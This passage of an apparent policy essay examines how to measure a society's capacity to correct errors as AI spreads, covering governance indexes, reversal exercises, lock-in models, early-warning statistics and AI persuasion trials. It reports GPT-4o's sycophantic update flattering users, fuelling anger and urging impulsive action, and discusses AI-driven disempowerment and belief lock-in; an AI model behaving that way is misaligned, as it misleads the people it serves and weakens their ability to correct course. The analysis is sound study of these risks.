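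Simpler measures are even easier to inflate. Oswald, in a dissertation on online political discussion, found that an automated toxicity score combined with comment length corresponded to established indicators of deliberative quality on Reddit. *Automating the Analysis of Online Deliberation* finds that a comment's length correlates with the amount of argument human coders find in it, while toxicity scores are related to how respectful it is. Both measures make sense for comments people write themselves, because someone who writes three paragraphs usually has something to argue. But a chatbot can produce three polite paragraphs from a one-line prompt.

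Direct evidence of how much AI has already distorted such scores is hard to find. Stolwijk's study used comments on YouTube videos posted between 2011 and 2019, so its accuracy figures are for software reading human prose. The ideal experiment would randomly assign people to write about a policy with or without an AI, score their texts, and then question everyone about the policy without help. If the AI group's texts scored higher but its answers were no better, the scores would no longer be good evidence of what the writers understood. The trials in which people did worse on their own after using AI make this result plausible, but they didn't score political arguments. Researchers would also need human coders, because an AI judge may favour text written by a similar model.

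Clear AI-written arguments can still help the people who read them, and Enríquez and colleagues think AI could help people express positions they struggle to put into words. If a shy resident uses AI to present a good argument to the council, the debate improves. The text score would then correctly show that the council heard better arguments, but an overseer would be wrong to conclude that residents had become better at reasoning.

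To measure residents' own reasoning, an overseer needs situations in which the AI can't easily answer for them. At committee hearings, witnesses read prepared statements and then answer questions. An overseer could score the two parts separately and compare the gap between them with the gap in hearings from before 2022. If the statements keep improving while the answers stay the same or get worse, AI drafting is a likely explanation, though professional speechwriters could produce the same pattern. The Deliberative Reason Index avoids the drafting problem because it uses a survey instead of scoring prose, but people must fill in the survey themselves. Umbelino and Veri's software, which researchers can use to study language models, can already have a model answer the survey in an assigned role. Any respondent with a chatbot could do much the same, so it would be safer to hold the survey in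 person.

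## How can a society's ability to change course be measured?

A public that reasons well can still be stuck with a bad decision if officials ignore its conclusions or nobody can undo the decision. For a society to change course, someone must notice the error, people must be free to point it out, those in charge must decide to correct it, and they must then carry out the correction.

One weak step can greatly reduce the share of errors a society corrects. Suppose each of the first three steps succeeds 90% of the time once the step before it has succeeded, but the fourth, reversal, succeeds only 20% of the time. The society will correct about 15% of its errors, even though the average success rate across the four steps is 72.5%. An overseer should therefore publish a result for each step.

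The breakdown resembles one that *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses for control in general. The paper defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which includes setting new goals when the old ones turn out badly. Control requires a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The paper gives the ozone layer as an example of humanity completing this loop. People detected that the layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer is gradually recovering. Freedom to object needs its own step here because the people who notice a society's errors often can't correct them themselves.

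### Measures for each step

| Step | Candidate measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing an error | Time from the first credible evidence to official acknowledgement | Proposed; researchers can reconstruct single cases |
| Noticing an error | Share of planted errors that officials catch | Proposed for governments; tried in experiments |
| Being free to say so | Expert ratings of free expression and civil liberties | Exists |
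| Deciding against it | Expert ratings of the checks on government | Exists |
| Deciding against it | Share of challenges to official decisions that succeed | Exists for many courts and tribunals, usually without a record of AI use |
| Reversing it | Time from acknowledgement to correction | Proposed; researchers can reconstruct single cases |
| Reversing it | Time and money needed to replace an AI system | Proposed |
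| Reversing it | Amount of work people can do without the AI | Tested on individuals; proposed for institutions |

Measures of how long a society takes to correct errors can mislead, because an uncorrected error has no end date. Suppose a country makes ten serious errors in a decade and corrects five easy ones in one year each and five hard ones in nine years each. Its average correction time is five years. In the next decade, it corrects the easy ones just as fast but never corrects the hard ones. If the average includes only completed corrections, it falls to one year, and the country appears to correct errors five times as fast. Reporting the share of known errors still uncorrected after five years would avoid this problem.

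The success rate of appeals can mislead in a similar way. Imagine a benefits office that makes 10,000 decisions a year, of which 400 are wrong. Claimants bring 200 appeals and win 80, a success rate of 40%. The office then starts using an AI to write its reasons. It still makes 400 wrong decisions, but the reasons sound so authoritative that only 100 people appeal, and 20 win. The share of wrong decisions that are corrected has dropped from 20% to 5%, yet the office could cite the halved success rate as proof that its decisions have improved. To find this out, someone has to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including those that nobody challenged. Dutch officials used AI to flag supposedly high-risk welfare applicants between 2013 and 2019, and thousands of families faced false accusations of fraud. Regular checks on a random sample of the flagged families might have exposed the problem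 much earlier.

Freedom to object is hard to judge from visible punishment, because a government that has frightened everyone into silence has few people left to punish. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (2025) estimates total repression separately from the part that people can see. In its results, total repression stayed close to its maximum throughout the period, while visible repression tended to rise. Counting only the visible part would have made people seem much freer at the start. AI could widen the gap between total and visible repression. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a state with AI-powered security services could predict and prevent unrest. Arrests at protests might then fall to zero because protest had become impossible.

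### What the governance indexes ask

Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, runs two surveys that come close to measuring the ability to change course. Its Transformation Index, or BTI, covers 137 countries that do not yet have a fully consolidated democracy and market economy. Its Sustainable Governance Indicators, or SGI, cover 30 countries in the OECD and the EU.

The most relevant BTI question, listed under policy learning, is "How innovative and flexible is the government?" According to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2026 Codebook for Country Assessments* (2024), an expert on the country answers with a score from 1 to 10, guided by four descriptions. A government that replaces failed policies with innovative ones gets a 10. One that can generally learn but has limited flexibility gets a 7, one that enforces its policies rigidly gets a 4, and one that is neither willing nor able to learn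 gets a 1. A second expert rates the country independently, and regional coordinators then adjust the scores to make countries comparable.

Dependence on AI could raise this score, because the codebook lists consultancy among a government's opportunities to learn. A ministry that took all its ideas from an AI adviser, and dropped a policy whenever the adviser recommended it, could look very flexible. The experts are also instructed to mark down learning that serves narrow aims, such as keeping a government in power, so the score combines a government's ability to learn with a judgment about how it uses that ability. They compare each rating with the country's previous ones, which helps keep the series consistent but could make them slow to register a sudden change.

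The closest question in the Sustainable Governance Indicators (SGI) comes under *Preparedness*, where experts judge how far a central government can foster "the capacity for strategic foresight and anticipatory innovation within its organization". A government could have an excellent foresight unit and still be unable to pay pensions if its AI supplier withdrew. The SGI also average across components. According to *Governing with Foresight*, an entry in the University of Gothenburg's Quality of Government data catalogue, coordination, consensus-building and sensemaking each contribute a third of the score, so a government with scores of 9, 9 and 3 would get a 7.

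QoG's *Good Governance* describes a more useful category from earlier editions, "institutional learning", which is a government's ability to reform its own arrangements. The 2024 edition has no category of that name, so an overseer can't simply continue the old series.

The accountability measures from V-Dem, the expert survey that also rates countries' public argument, fit the middle two steps well. They cover how far a government is held to account by voters (vertical accountability), by legislatures, courts and watchdogs (horizontal), and by the media and civil society (diagonal). *Assessing Progress in Sustainable Governance in EU and OECD Countries* (Schiller and Hellmann, 2025) uses the same three headings for the democratic part of the SGI.

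Formal checks can remain in place after people have stopped checking anything. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea in May 2026. Many people thought its slogan, allegedly written with an AI tool, mocked the victims of a 1980 massacre. Seven people had reportedly approved the promotion in four stages, some without opening the attachments, and the slogan was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval. Kulveit and colleagues fear something similar in government, where politicians would nominally make decisions while AI systems advised them on which laws to pass, drafted those laws and explained what existing law means.

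The indexes seem able to detect a change of government. Poland came 29th out of 30 in the overall SGI ranking, which used evidence up to January 2024. Mateusz Morawiecki's government had left office in December 2023. The BTI, which used evidence up to January 2025, names Poland among the countries where policy learning had visibly improved. The two indexes measure different things, so these results don't prove that the new government caused the improvement, but that is the obvious explanation.

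Dependence on AI is much harder for these experts to see. They judge governments by events, policies and decisions, and a dependent government may perform well on all of these until it has to act without AI. They would also notice the dependence late. The most recent Sustainable Governance Indicators survey ended in January 2024, so its evidence was more than two and a half years old by the autumn of 2026. Bertelsmann Stiftung could improve both surveys by asking which main government functions officials could perform for a month without their AI supplier. To answer, experts would probably have to ask the officials, who might not know.

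### Counting what AI does

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures aimed directly at AI. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and that AI may remove this need. They would therefore track how much each system still depends on human participation.

| System | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; unsupervised spending by AI |
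| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content made mainly by people or by AI; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; changes in how culture passes from person to person |
| Politics | The complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services; how much elections and other democratic mechanisms affect outcomes |

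Labour's share of GDP already has a long record, and in the United States it has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Most of the other measures would need new data, and some need a clear definition first. For example, if an AI ranks five possible factory sites and the board picks the top one, it isn't obvious who made the decision. No later study appears to have calculated all of the measures.

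The closest thing to a measure of this ability is a simulation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year through reliance on AI, and tests rates from 3% to 15%. If these losses simply compounded, capacity would halve in about eight years at 8%, 23 years at 3% and four years at 15%. Nobody has measured the rate in an actual government. The 8% comes from research on organisations and individual skills, including a study that found skill losses of 10% to 15% a month under AI reliance. Even a 10% monthly loss would compound to about 72% in a year, so it is unclear how well that study supports an assumption of 8% a year.

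Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many of these systems lack external reference points. An engineer can check a thermometer in melting ice, but there is no comparable check for measures of how well a culture or an economy serves human interests. If AI's share of GDP reached 30%, that figure would not show whether people had lost much influence. The paper leaves open how to distinguish AI that strengthens people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and where the tipping points lie.

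These measures also leave out what people could do without AI if they had to, which affects a society's ability to change course. Suppose two tax agencies both use AI for 70% of their assessments. One has kept trained assessors and holds its own records, while the other has dismissed its assessors and stores its records in a format that only its supplier can read. They have the same AI share, but only the first could easily stop using AI.

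### Testing a reversal by attempting one

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political theorists should worry less about who ought to rule than about how people can remove bad rulers without bloodshed. He similarly thought that scientific theories earned credit by surviving serious attempts to refute them. By that standard, a minister's assurance that the government could always switch its AI off deserves little credit until somebody has tried. If nobody attempts a reversal, there is no record of whether it would have worked, so a country with no failed reversals may just have been lucky enough never to need a reversal.

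Some companies have unintentionally tested their ability to change course. Klarna, a payments company, reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 agents. The assistant resolved routine queries in under two minutes, while people took eleven. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna's chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna could reverse course because people outside the company still knew how to do the work. If every company had made the same change ten years earlier, there might have been nobody with those skills to hire.

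Experiments on individuals suggest that such skills can weaken quickly. In one of the randomized trials on persistence mentioned earlier, people practised fractions with an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. These people solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. Chin and colleagues also cite research in which AI tools helped people detect misinformation, but long use made them considerably worse at it once the tools were gone. That would weaken a society's ability to notice a problem as well as its ability to reverse course.

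They recommend that organisations hand over work to AI in small, reversible stages and keep a fallback plan in case they have to withdraw the AI. An overseer could test the plan with a reversal exercise. For example, a benefits office might turn off its AI for one day each quarter, on a date the staff don't know in advance. Suppose staff handled 1,000 claims a day before the office adopted AI, the office now handles 3,000, and the same number of staff complete 600 during the exercise. That is 20% of present output, which ministers can use to judge how badly the public would suffer in a sudden shutdown. It is also 60% of output before AI, which is the better measure of how much ability staff have lost. The completed claims also need checking for accuracy, because tired staff could meet a target by approving every claim.

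A few successful exercises would be only weak evidence of a low failure rate. If ten in a row succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. After thirty straight successes, that upper limit falls to about 10%. Large agencies with many local offices could reach thirty fairly quickly by testing a few offices at a time, which would also limit the harm to claimants.

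Overseers should test whether an office can replace its AI system, as well as whether it can work without one. By late 2025, three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, so an office that changes supplier may get a system with similar faults. The test should include cases on which the old system is known to fail, so that overseers can check whether the new one fails on them too.

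Legislatures could run their own exercises using laws that lapse unless legislators renew them. Forethought recommends such laws for other reasons, and they force a decision at a fixed date. But if legislators renew all 200 laws that come due after reading AI-written summaries, the record doesn't show whether they could have refused. They could review a few of the laws without AI and compare the results with those of the AI-assisted reviews.

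The main weakness of an exercise is that everyone knows the loss of the AI is temporary. Staff will put up with a bad day and the public with a delayed payment, but that doesn't show whether they would accept a permanent change, especially if they had grown attached to what they were losing.

### The reversals of GPT-4o

OpenAI found this much harder in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

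OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update that made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests before launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and it gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions when it decided to launch.

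The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full reversal was complete roughly five days after launch. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used the product each week.

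OpenAI reversed course quickly because it still had the old version and could decide alone. The failure came before launch, when testers noticed the problem and were free to say so, but their warning didn't change the decision. A measure of time from evidence to correction would therefore show a faster correction if it started at launch than if it started with the testers' remarks. OpenAI has since promised to block launches based on such impressions, even when the numbers look good.

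Withdrawing GPT-4o altogether took much longer. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but restored it for paying subscribers after what The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes as hard pushback. Some users had become attached to the model. OpenAI (2026) reports that these users wanted more time to move their work to other models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after the first attempt. Business and education customers could keep using it inside customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026).

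The two episodes aren't a controlled comparison. In April, users got back a version of the same model they had used a few days earlier. In August, they lost a model that had been available for over a year, and some had practical reasons to object. Still, the difference suggests that an AI system can become harder to withdraw the longer people use it, even when the technical work is easy.

How an overseer should count the August restoration is also debatable. OpenAI reversed a decision after hearing that many customers thought it was a mistake, which looks like a healthy ability to change course. But if the overseer had wanted GPT-4o gone because it was too eager to please, the same event would count as a failed reversal. A simple tally of reversals would record both April and August as successes.

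By the time OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. OpenAI had used users' complaints to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and it went ahead with the retirement only once those changes were in place. Most users had therefore accepted a replacement designed partly to suit them, and the low figure doesn't measure how many would have accepted one without the qualities they had asked for.

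## Do the indicators move before the harm does?

If AI influence gets harder to reverse the longer it lasts, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests, an overseer needs early warning. The worst outcome is lock-in, in which a belief, value or arrangement has become dominant and very hard to reverse. An indicator that moves only after lock-in is too late to help prevent it, even if the indicator is accurate.

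To test whether an indicator gives early warning, researchers would need records from many societies, including some where AI influence caused lasting harm and some where it didn't. AI is too new for such records to exist. The available evidence comes from mathematical models, simulated people, ecosystems and past declines of democracy.

### How repetition can make an error permanent

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that children need about seven hours of homework a week. The developer trains the next version on conversations like this one, and the new version tells the user that seven hours sounds right. The user takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more certain, although the chatbot's answer came partly from users like them. The version after that learns from a more confident user. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop can lock a whole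 population into false beliefs.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users try to estimate the same quantity. In each round everyone makes a new observation, which is right on average but includes random error. Users report their beliefs only to the AI, which combines them and reports back. The AI gives each user's confidence a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's confidence a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party's confidence as much as one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means discounting it to a tenth.

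If A is the AI's confidence and H is each user's, then in each round

A(next) = confidence from the AI's own observations + (N − 1)λ₁H

H(next) = confidence from the user's own observations + λ₂A.

Confidence that passes from the AI to its users and back therefore returns multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. The threshold for lock-in is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

With 100 users and one AI, N is 101, so if the two weights are equal, the threshold weight is 0.1. At a weight of 0.09, each trip around the loop multiplies borrowed confidence by 0.81, leaving less than 1% after 25 trips. At 0.11, the multiplier is 1.21, and after 25 trips borrowed confidence is about 117 times its starting level.

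Below the threshold, new observations keep their influence and everyone's belief approaches the truth. Above it, confidence recycled from the earliest observations grows exponentially, and new observations soon have almost no influence. Everyone becomes certain of a value that depends on the random errors in those early observations. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times with a product of 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

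The theorem's proof and result concern the combined beliefs that people hold after hearing from the AI. The theorem as printed appears to use the symbol for people's private beliefs instead, but these average only a person's own observations and approach the truth in any case.

The theorem shows that beliefs in this model miss the truth, but they may miss it only slightly. An average of 100 users' early observations would usually be quite close. The danger is greater if early users share a mistake, but the model excludes this by assuming that their errors are independent.

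The model may also overstate how easily a large population would cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each member of a group less weight as the group grows. If an AI gave its users a total weight of 1, however many there were, they would cross the threshold only if they trusted the AI's confidence more than their own. The model also leaves out some forces that counter lock-in, such as fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human opinions.

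If an overseer could estimate both weights, it might see the threshold approaching before beliefs had changed much. Experiments on advice-taking give some idea of how heavily users rely on an AI. But only the developer knows how strongly training pulls the AI towards its users' opinions, and the paper doesn't estimate either weight from real use.

### Simulated agents and real users

Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 agents with the language model GPT-4.1 Nano. The agents began with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which took its views from the agents. Another model scored every opinion from 0 to 1. On all four topics, diversity of opinion fell until the agents clustered near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Eight runs gave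 the same pattern.

These simulations are the paper's only evidence that a loss of diversity comes before lock-in. They are weak evidence that it would give useful early warning, because any group that reaches consensus loses diversity on the way, and a simulated round doesn't correspond to any number of months or years. The instructions also encouraged agreement by describing the authority as an expert and requiring agents to take an unambiguous stance, and the published transcripts show agents with "elevated" trust in the authority. Lock-in differs from ordinary agreement in that the group ignores new evidence, but the agents received none, so the simulations can't distinguish the two. Every run ended in convergence, so the simulations also can't show how often diversity falls and then recovers, which would be a false alarm.

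For evidence from real users, the researchers analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through another website over a year. Software extracted 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, grouping specific concepts into broader and broader clusters. The researchers then calculated what they call lineage diversity:

D = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T

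T is the number of concepts in the whole tree. S is the size of the smallest cluster that contains both of two concepts drawn at random from users' messages. The average is over all such pairs. Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. If the smallest such cluster is the whole tree for every pair, T/S is 1 and D is 1. If it has 100 concepts for every pair, T/S is 100 and D is 0.5. If all users mention the same concept, D is 0.

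A single popular topic can greatly lower this score. If one concept accounts for a tenth of all mentions and the rest are unrelated, about 1% of pairs are identical, so the average of T/S is about 101 and D is again about 0.5. The score also measures topics rather than positions. Messages for and against abortion both contain the concept "abortion", so opinions could converge without changing D.

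The researchers focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion. Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. They could also study three occasions when the website switched to a newer version of a model, trained on more recent human data. The trend in diversity turned downwards each time, although for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo switch the result depended on the measure of diversity. A new version can differ from the old one in many ways, so these downturns don't show that recycled opinions were the cause.

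The mix of users might also have changed around a switch. To rule this out, the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually and adjusted for the date, the user's language and other factors. Diversity still tended to be lower after a switch, but the result on the main measure narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.07), and only two of the six measures reached it. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occur. WildChat can't be used to measure a lead time in any case, because there is no sign that these users ever reached lock-in.

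### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists have studied a more general kind of early warning. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. Scheffer and colleagues described its use as a warning sign in *Nature* in 2009. *Unifying deterministic and stochastic ecological dynamics via a landscape-flux approach* (2021) describes how an observer would see fluctuations get larger and last longer.

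The simplest equation for such a tipping point is

dx/dt = c − x²

where x is the state of the system, such as the health of a lake, and c represents the conditions that keep it stable. While c is positive, the system rests at x = √c. After a small disturbance it returns there at a rate of k = 2√c. As conditions worsen, c approaches zero and so does the rate of return. Once c is negative the system has no resting point nearby, and it collapses.

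Slow recovery also makes fluctuations larger, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. If random disturbances have strength σ, the variance of x over time is about σ²/(2k). Suppose c falls from 1 to 0.04, so that k falls from 2 to 0.4. Disturbances then last five times as long, and the variance is five times as large. The resting level falls too, but an observer who doesn't know where the tipping point is can't judge the danger from the level alone. (Variance here describes how much one measure fluctuates over time, not how far apart people's opinions are.)

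An overseer could apply this idea by tracking how long people go on believing a rumour after someone has disproved it. If belief in such rumours used to halve within two weeks and now takes two months, the public may be losing its ability to correct itself, even if yearly surveys of trust look normal. However, it isn't clear that public reasoning has tipping points of this kind.

Even where such a tipping point exists, the warning can be hard to detect. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) fitted a stable model and a model approaching collapse to each of three datasets. They simulated 500 records from each model and tested whether a rising trend in variance could be used to distinguish the two kinds.

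| Original data | Observations | Collapses detected if 5% of stable records raise an alarm | Stable records that raise an alarm if 90% of collapses are detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated animal population | 40 | 25% | 49% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory | 16 | 5% | 81% |
| Antarctic ice-core record | 121 | 5.4% | 93% |

For the water fleas, the alarm went off about as often in stable systems as in failing ones. The conditions were also favourable, because the failing records came from a model with the kind of tipping point that rising variance is supposed to reveal. A more sophisticated method, which compares how well the two models fit the data, detected 61%, 34% and 100% of collapses with the same rate of false alarms, but researchers must know what kind of tipping point to expect before they can use it. An agency that runs a yearly survey would also need 16 years to collect as many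 observations as there were for the water fleas.

Some collapses give no such warning. Boettiger and Hastings list large outside shocks, chance fluctuations that push a system past its tipping point, and conditions that change too quickly for a trend to appear. An AI update could change conditions that quickly, since OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic version of GPT-4o in two days. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, add that some systems slow down without shifting abruptly. The signal may be of little practical use even in a system as closely monitored as a beehive, according to *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026).

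Past cases in which warning signs preceded a collapse can mislead too, because researchers tend to study systems they already know collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations in an environment that never got worse. A small fraction collapsed anyway by chance. Before 266 such collapses, variance and other warning signs were more likely to rise than in identical populations that survived. A chance collapse requires a run of losses close together, which looks much like slow recovery.

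These warnings don't count as successful predictions, even though the populations did collapse, because a population in that condition would usually have recovered. The paper's title refers to the prosecutor's fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a defendant is probably guilty because the evidence would be unlikely if they were innocent. A researcher who finds that diversity fell before ten known cases of harmful AI influence would make a similar mistake by calling the fall a reliable warning without knowing how often diversity fell and no harm followed.

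### Polarization that won't reverse

Tipping points also affect how much an overseer can achieve after an alarm. Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, simulated a legislature with two parties of 50 members, who each hold positions on ten issues. At each step, one member compares themselves with another. The distance between them is

D = β × party distance + (1 − β) × issue distance.

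Party distance is 0 within a party and 1 between parties, and β is the strength of party identity. Members usually move toward colleagues who are near them and away from those who are far.

Suppose members tolerate a distance of about 0.5, and two members of different parties have an issue distance of 0.3. If β is 0.2, their total distance is 0.44, and the chance that one moves towards the other is 65%. If β rises to 0.5, the total distance rises to 0.65 and the chance drops to 18%. The members haven't changed their minds about any issue, but they now mostly push each other away. A survey of their opinions at this point wouldn't detect the change, but a question about party identity would.

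Macy's team then introduced a common threat, such as a pandemic, as an extra issue on which all members initially agreed. Once polarization had passed a critical level, even this might not reunite the parties. The simulations also showed hysteresis, meaning that restoring earlier conditions doesn't necessarily undo a change. For example, polarization might surge when β rises above 0.4 but subside only when β falls below 0.2. An overseer who responded to an alarm at 0.45 by lowering β to 0.35 would see no improvement. According to *The Tipping Point for Legislative Polarization*, published by Rensselaer, where several of the researchers work, lowering such settings reversed polarization in some cases, but in others no recovery was possible.

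Macy and colleagues found the tipping points hard to predict, even though they had written every rule of the simulation. An overseer of a real society would know much less. Their model describes small groups in which everyone interacts, and they built it to suggest hypotheses rather than forecast events. But Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*, also found hysteresis in a model of social identity across a whole society. If either model is roughly right, an alarm based on polarization itself may come too late, and basing it on the conditions that drive polarization, such as party identity and tolerance of disagreement, would be safer.

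### What falls first when democracies decline

Past declines of democracy offer a way to test the indicators in real societies, though not for harm caused by AI. Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization*, examined 69 episodes between 1900 and 2021 in which a democracy became substantially less democratic. They used 31 of V-Dem's expert ratings to work out which parts of democracy declined first.

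Accountability to legislatures, courts and watchdogs usually declined first, then accountability to the media and civil society, and finally accountability to voters. Among individual ratings, those for harassment of journalists, oversight of the executive, and the breadth and independence of public discussion tended to fall early, while the rating for the right to vote was among the last to fall. The public discussion rating is also part of V-Dem's deliberative component, so its early decline is the best historical evidence that a measure of public reasoning can move before the most serious political damage.

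The method makes this evidence weaker than it appears. The researchers compared ratings in pairs, on a common scale from 0 to 4, and inferred that whichever rating was higher for most of an episode declined later. If the rating for elections fell from 4 to 3 in the same year that the rating for public discussion fell from 3 to 2, the method would still place the decline in elections later, because their rating was higher throughout. The researchers also deliberately ignored how much time passed between changes, so the analysis can suggest the order of declines but not how many months or years separate them.

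An early fall in an indicator also does little to predict how an episode will end. Democracy broke down in 62 of the 69 episodes and survived in seven, and the indicators fell in much the same order in both groups. In the 2022 study, oversight of the executive, legislative investigations and the independence of election authorities declined earlier where democracy broke down, but with only seven survivors, that comparison is fragile. *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2025), a revised analysis of 63 episodes, describes the overall sequence as "remarkably similar" whether or not democracy survived.

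Every country in both versions became less democratic, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from these studies. Harassment of journalists may also increase in many democracies that soon recover. To find out, researchers would have to include those countries and count how often an early fall in the indicators led to nothing worse.

The order in which institutions weaken has also changed. Since the mid-1990s, the media and civil society have tended to weaken later in the process than before, so an overseer relying on the older pattern would now get the warning later. Harm from AI might follow yet another order, since an AI could change what citizens believe without any politician first weakening a court.

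### How many alarms would be real?

An indicator can move early and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the chance that harmful steering begins in a given year is 5%. An indicator detects 80% of these cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other years. In 1,000 years of observations, such as 50 countries over 20 years, there would be 50 cases of harm, and the indicator would detect 40 of them. It would also raise 95 false alarms in the remaining 950 years. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, would be real:

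0.05 × 0.8 / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30.

An alarm therefore raises the probability of harm from 5% to 30%, which justifies an investigation but not the withdrawal of a widely used AI system. A year without an alarm is fairly reassuring, because only 10 of the 865 such years, or about 1%, involve harm.

An 80% detection rate may be optimistic. If the indicator performed like rising variance in Boettiger and Hastings's simulated population, with 25% detection and 5% false alarms, 21% of alarms would be real. If it performed as badly as rising variance did for the water fleas, 5% would be real, so an alarm would add no information.

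The agency could wait until the alarm goes off two years in a row. If errors in the two years are independent and harm lasts through both, 77% of these double alarms would reflect real harm. But the agency would detect only 64% of cases, and it would detect them a year later. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a recession or a bitter election campaign can distort the results for more than one year.

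### Yearly measures and faster change

Many of the measures that cover whole countries are yearly and take time to publish. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2025*, for example, came out in March 2025 and covers 2024, so a change in public debate in January 2024 would have appeared there 14 months later. A delay this long matters more if AI shortens the time in which harm becomes permanent.

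The table shows, with invented numbers, how delays use up lead time. Harm becomes permanent after two years in the slow case and after one year in the fast cases. The wait for the next survey is an average.

| | Slow harm, yearly survey | Fast harm, yearly survey | Fast harm, monthly survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the harm is permanent | 24 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time until the change is large enough to detect | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months |
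| Wait for the next survey | 6 months | 6 months | Half a month |
| Analysis and publication | 3 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Lead time left | 9 months | None | 7.5 months |

If the harm happens twice as fast, the lead time from a yearly survey drops from nine months to zero, because the survey and its publication take as long as before. If the change also becomes detectable just after a survey, the alarm comes six months too late.

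AI models already change faster than yearly measures can follow. The names of two GPT-4 versions in WildChat contain dates less than 12 weeks apart, so people could use both between one yearly survey and the next. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was released and withdrawn within a week. An annual survey would probably have missed it or mixed its effects with those of the other versions people used that year.

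Measuring more often produces more false alarms. If each reading has a 10% chance of a false alarm and an agency takes monthly readings, about 72% of harmless years will include at least one. To bring this down to 10%, the agency would have to reduce the chance for each reading to about 0.9%. With ordinary random error, a change would then have to be nearly twice as large to set off the alarm. Fast harm might cause a change that large quickly, but a slow drift could remain below it for years. The agency could use monthly readings to catch sudden changes and compare yearly averages to catch slow ones.

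Overseers can also gain time by delaying when a decision becomes permanent. A legislature could require two votes, 18 months apart, on any constitutional change that relied heavily on AI advice. An alarm that came six months after the first vote would still come a year before the final one. The rule would also delay good changes by 18 months, so it makes sense only for the decisions that would be hardest to undo.

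## Can a change be traced to an AI and told apart from honest help?

An agency that gets a warning between two votes on a constitutional change has to find the cause quickly. A new AI model, an election campaign and a recession may all have come within the same few months. The agency needs to know whether AI can shift opinions enough to explain the warning, and whether its surveys could detect a shift of that size.

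### How far conversations move opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, covering 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant talked to one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with no persuasive conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

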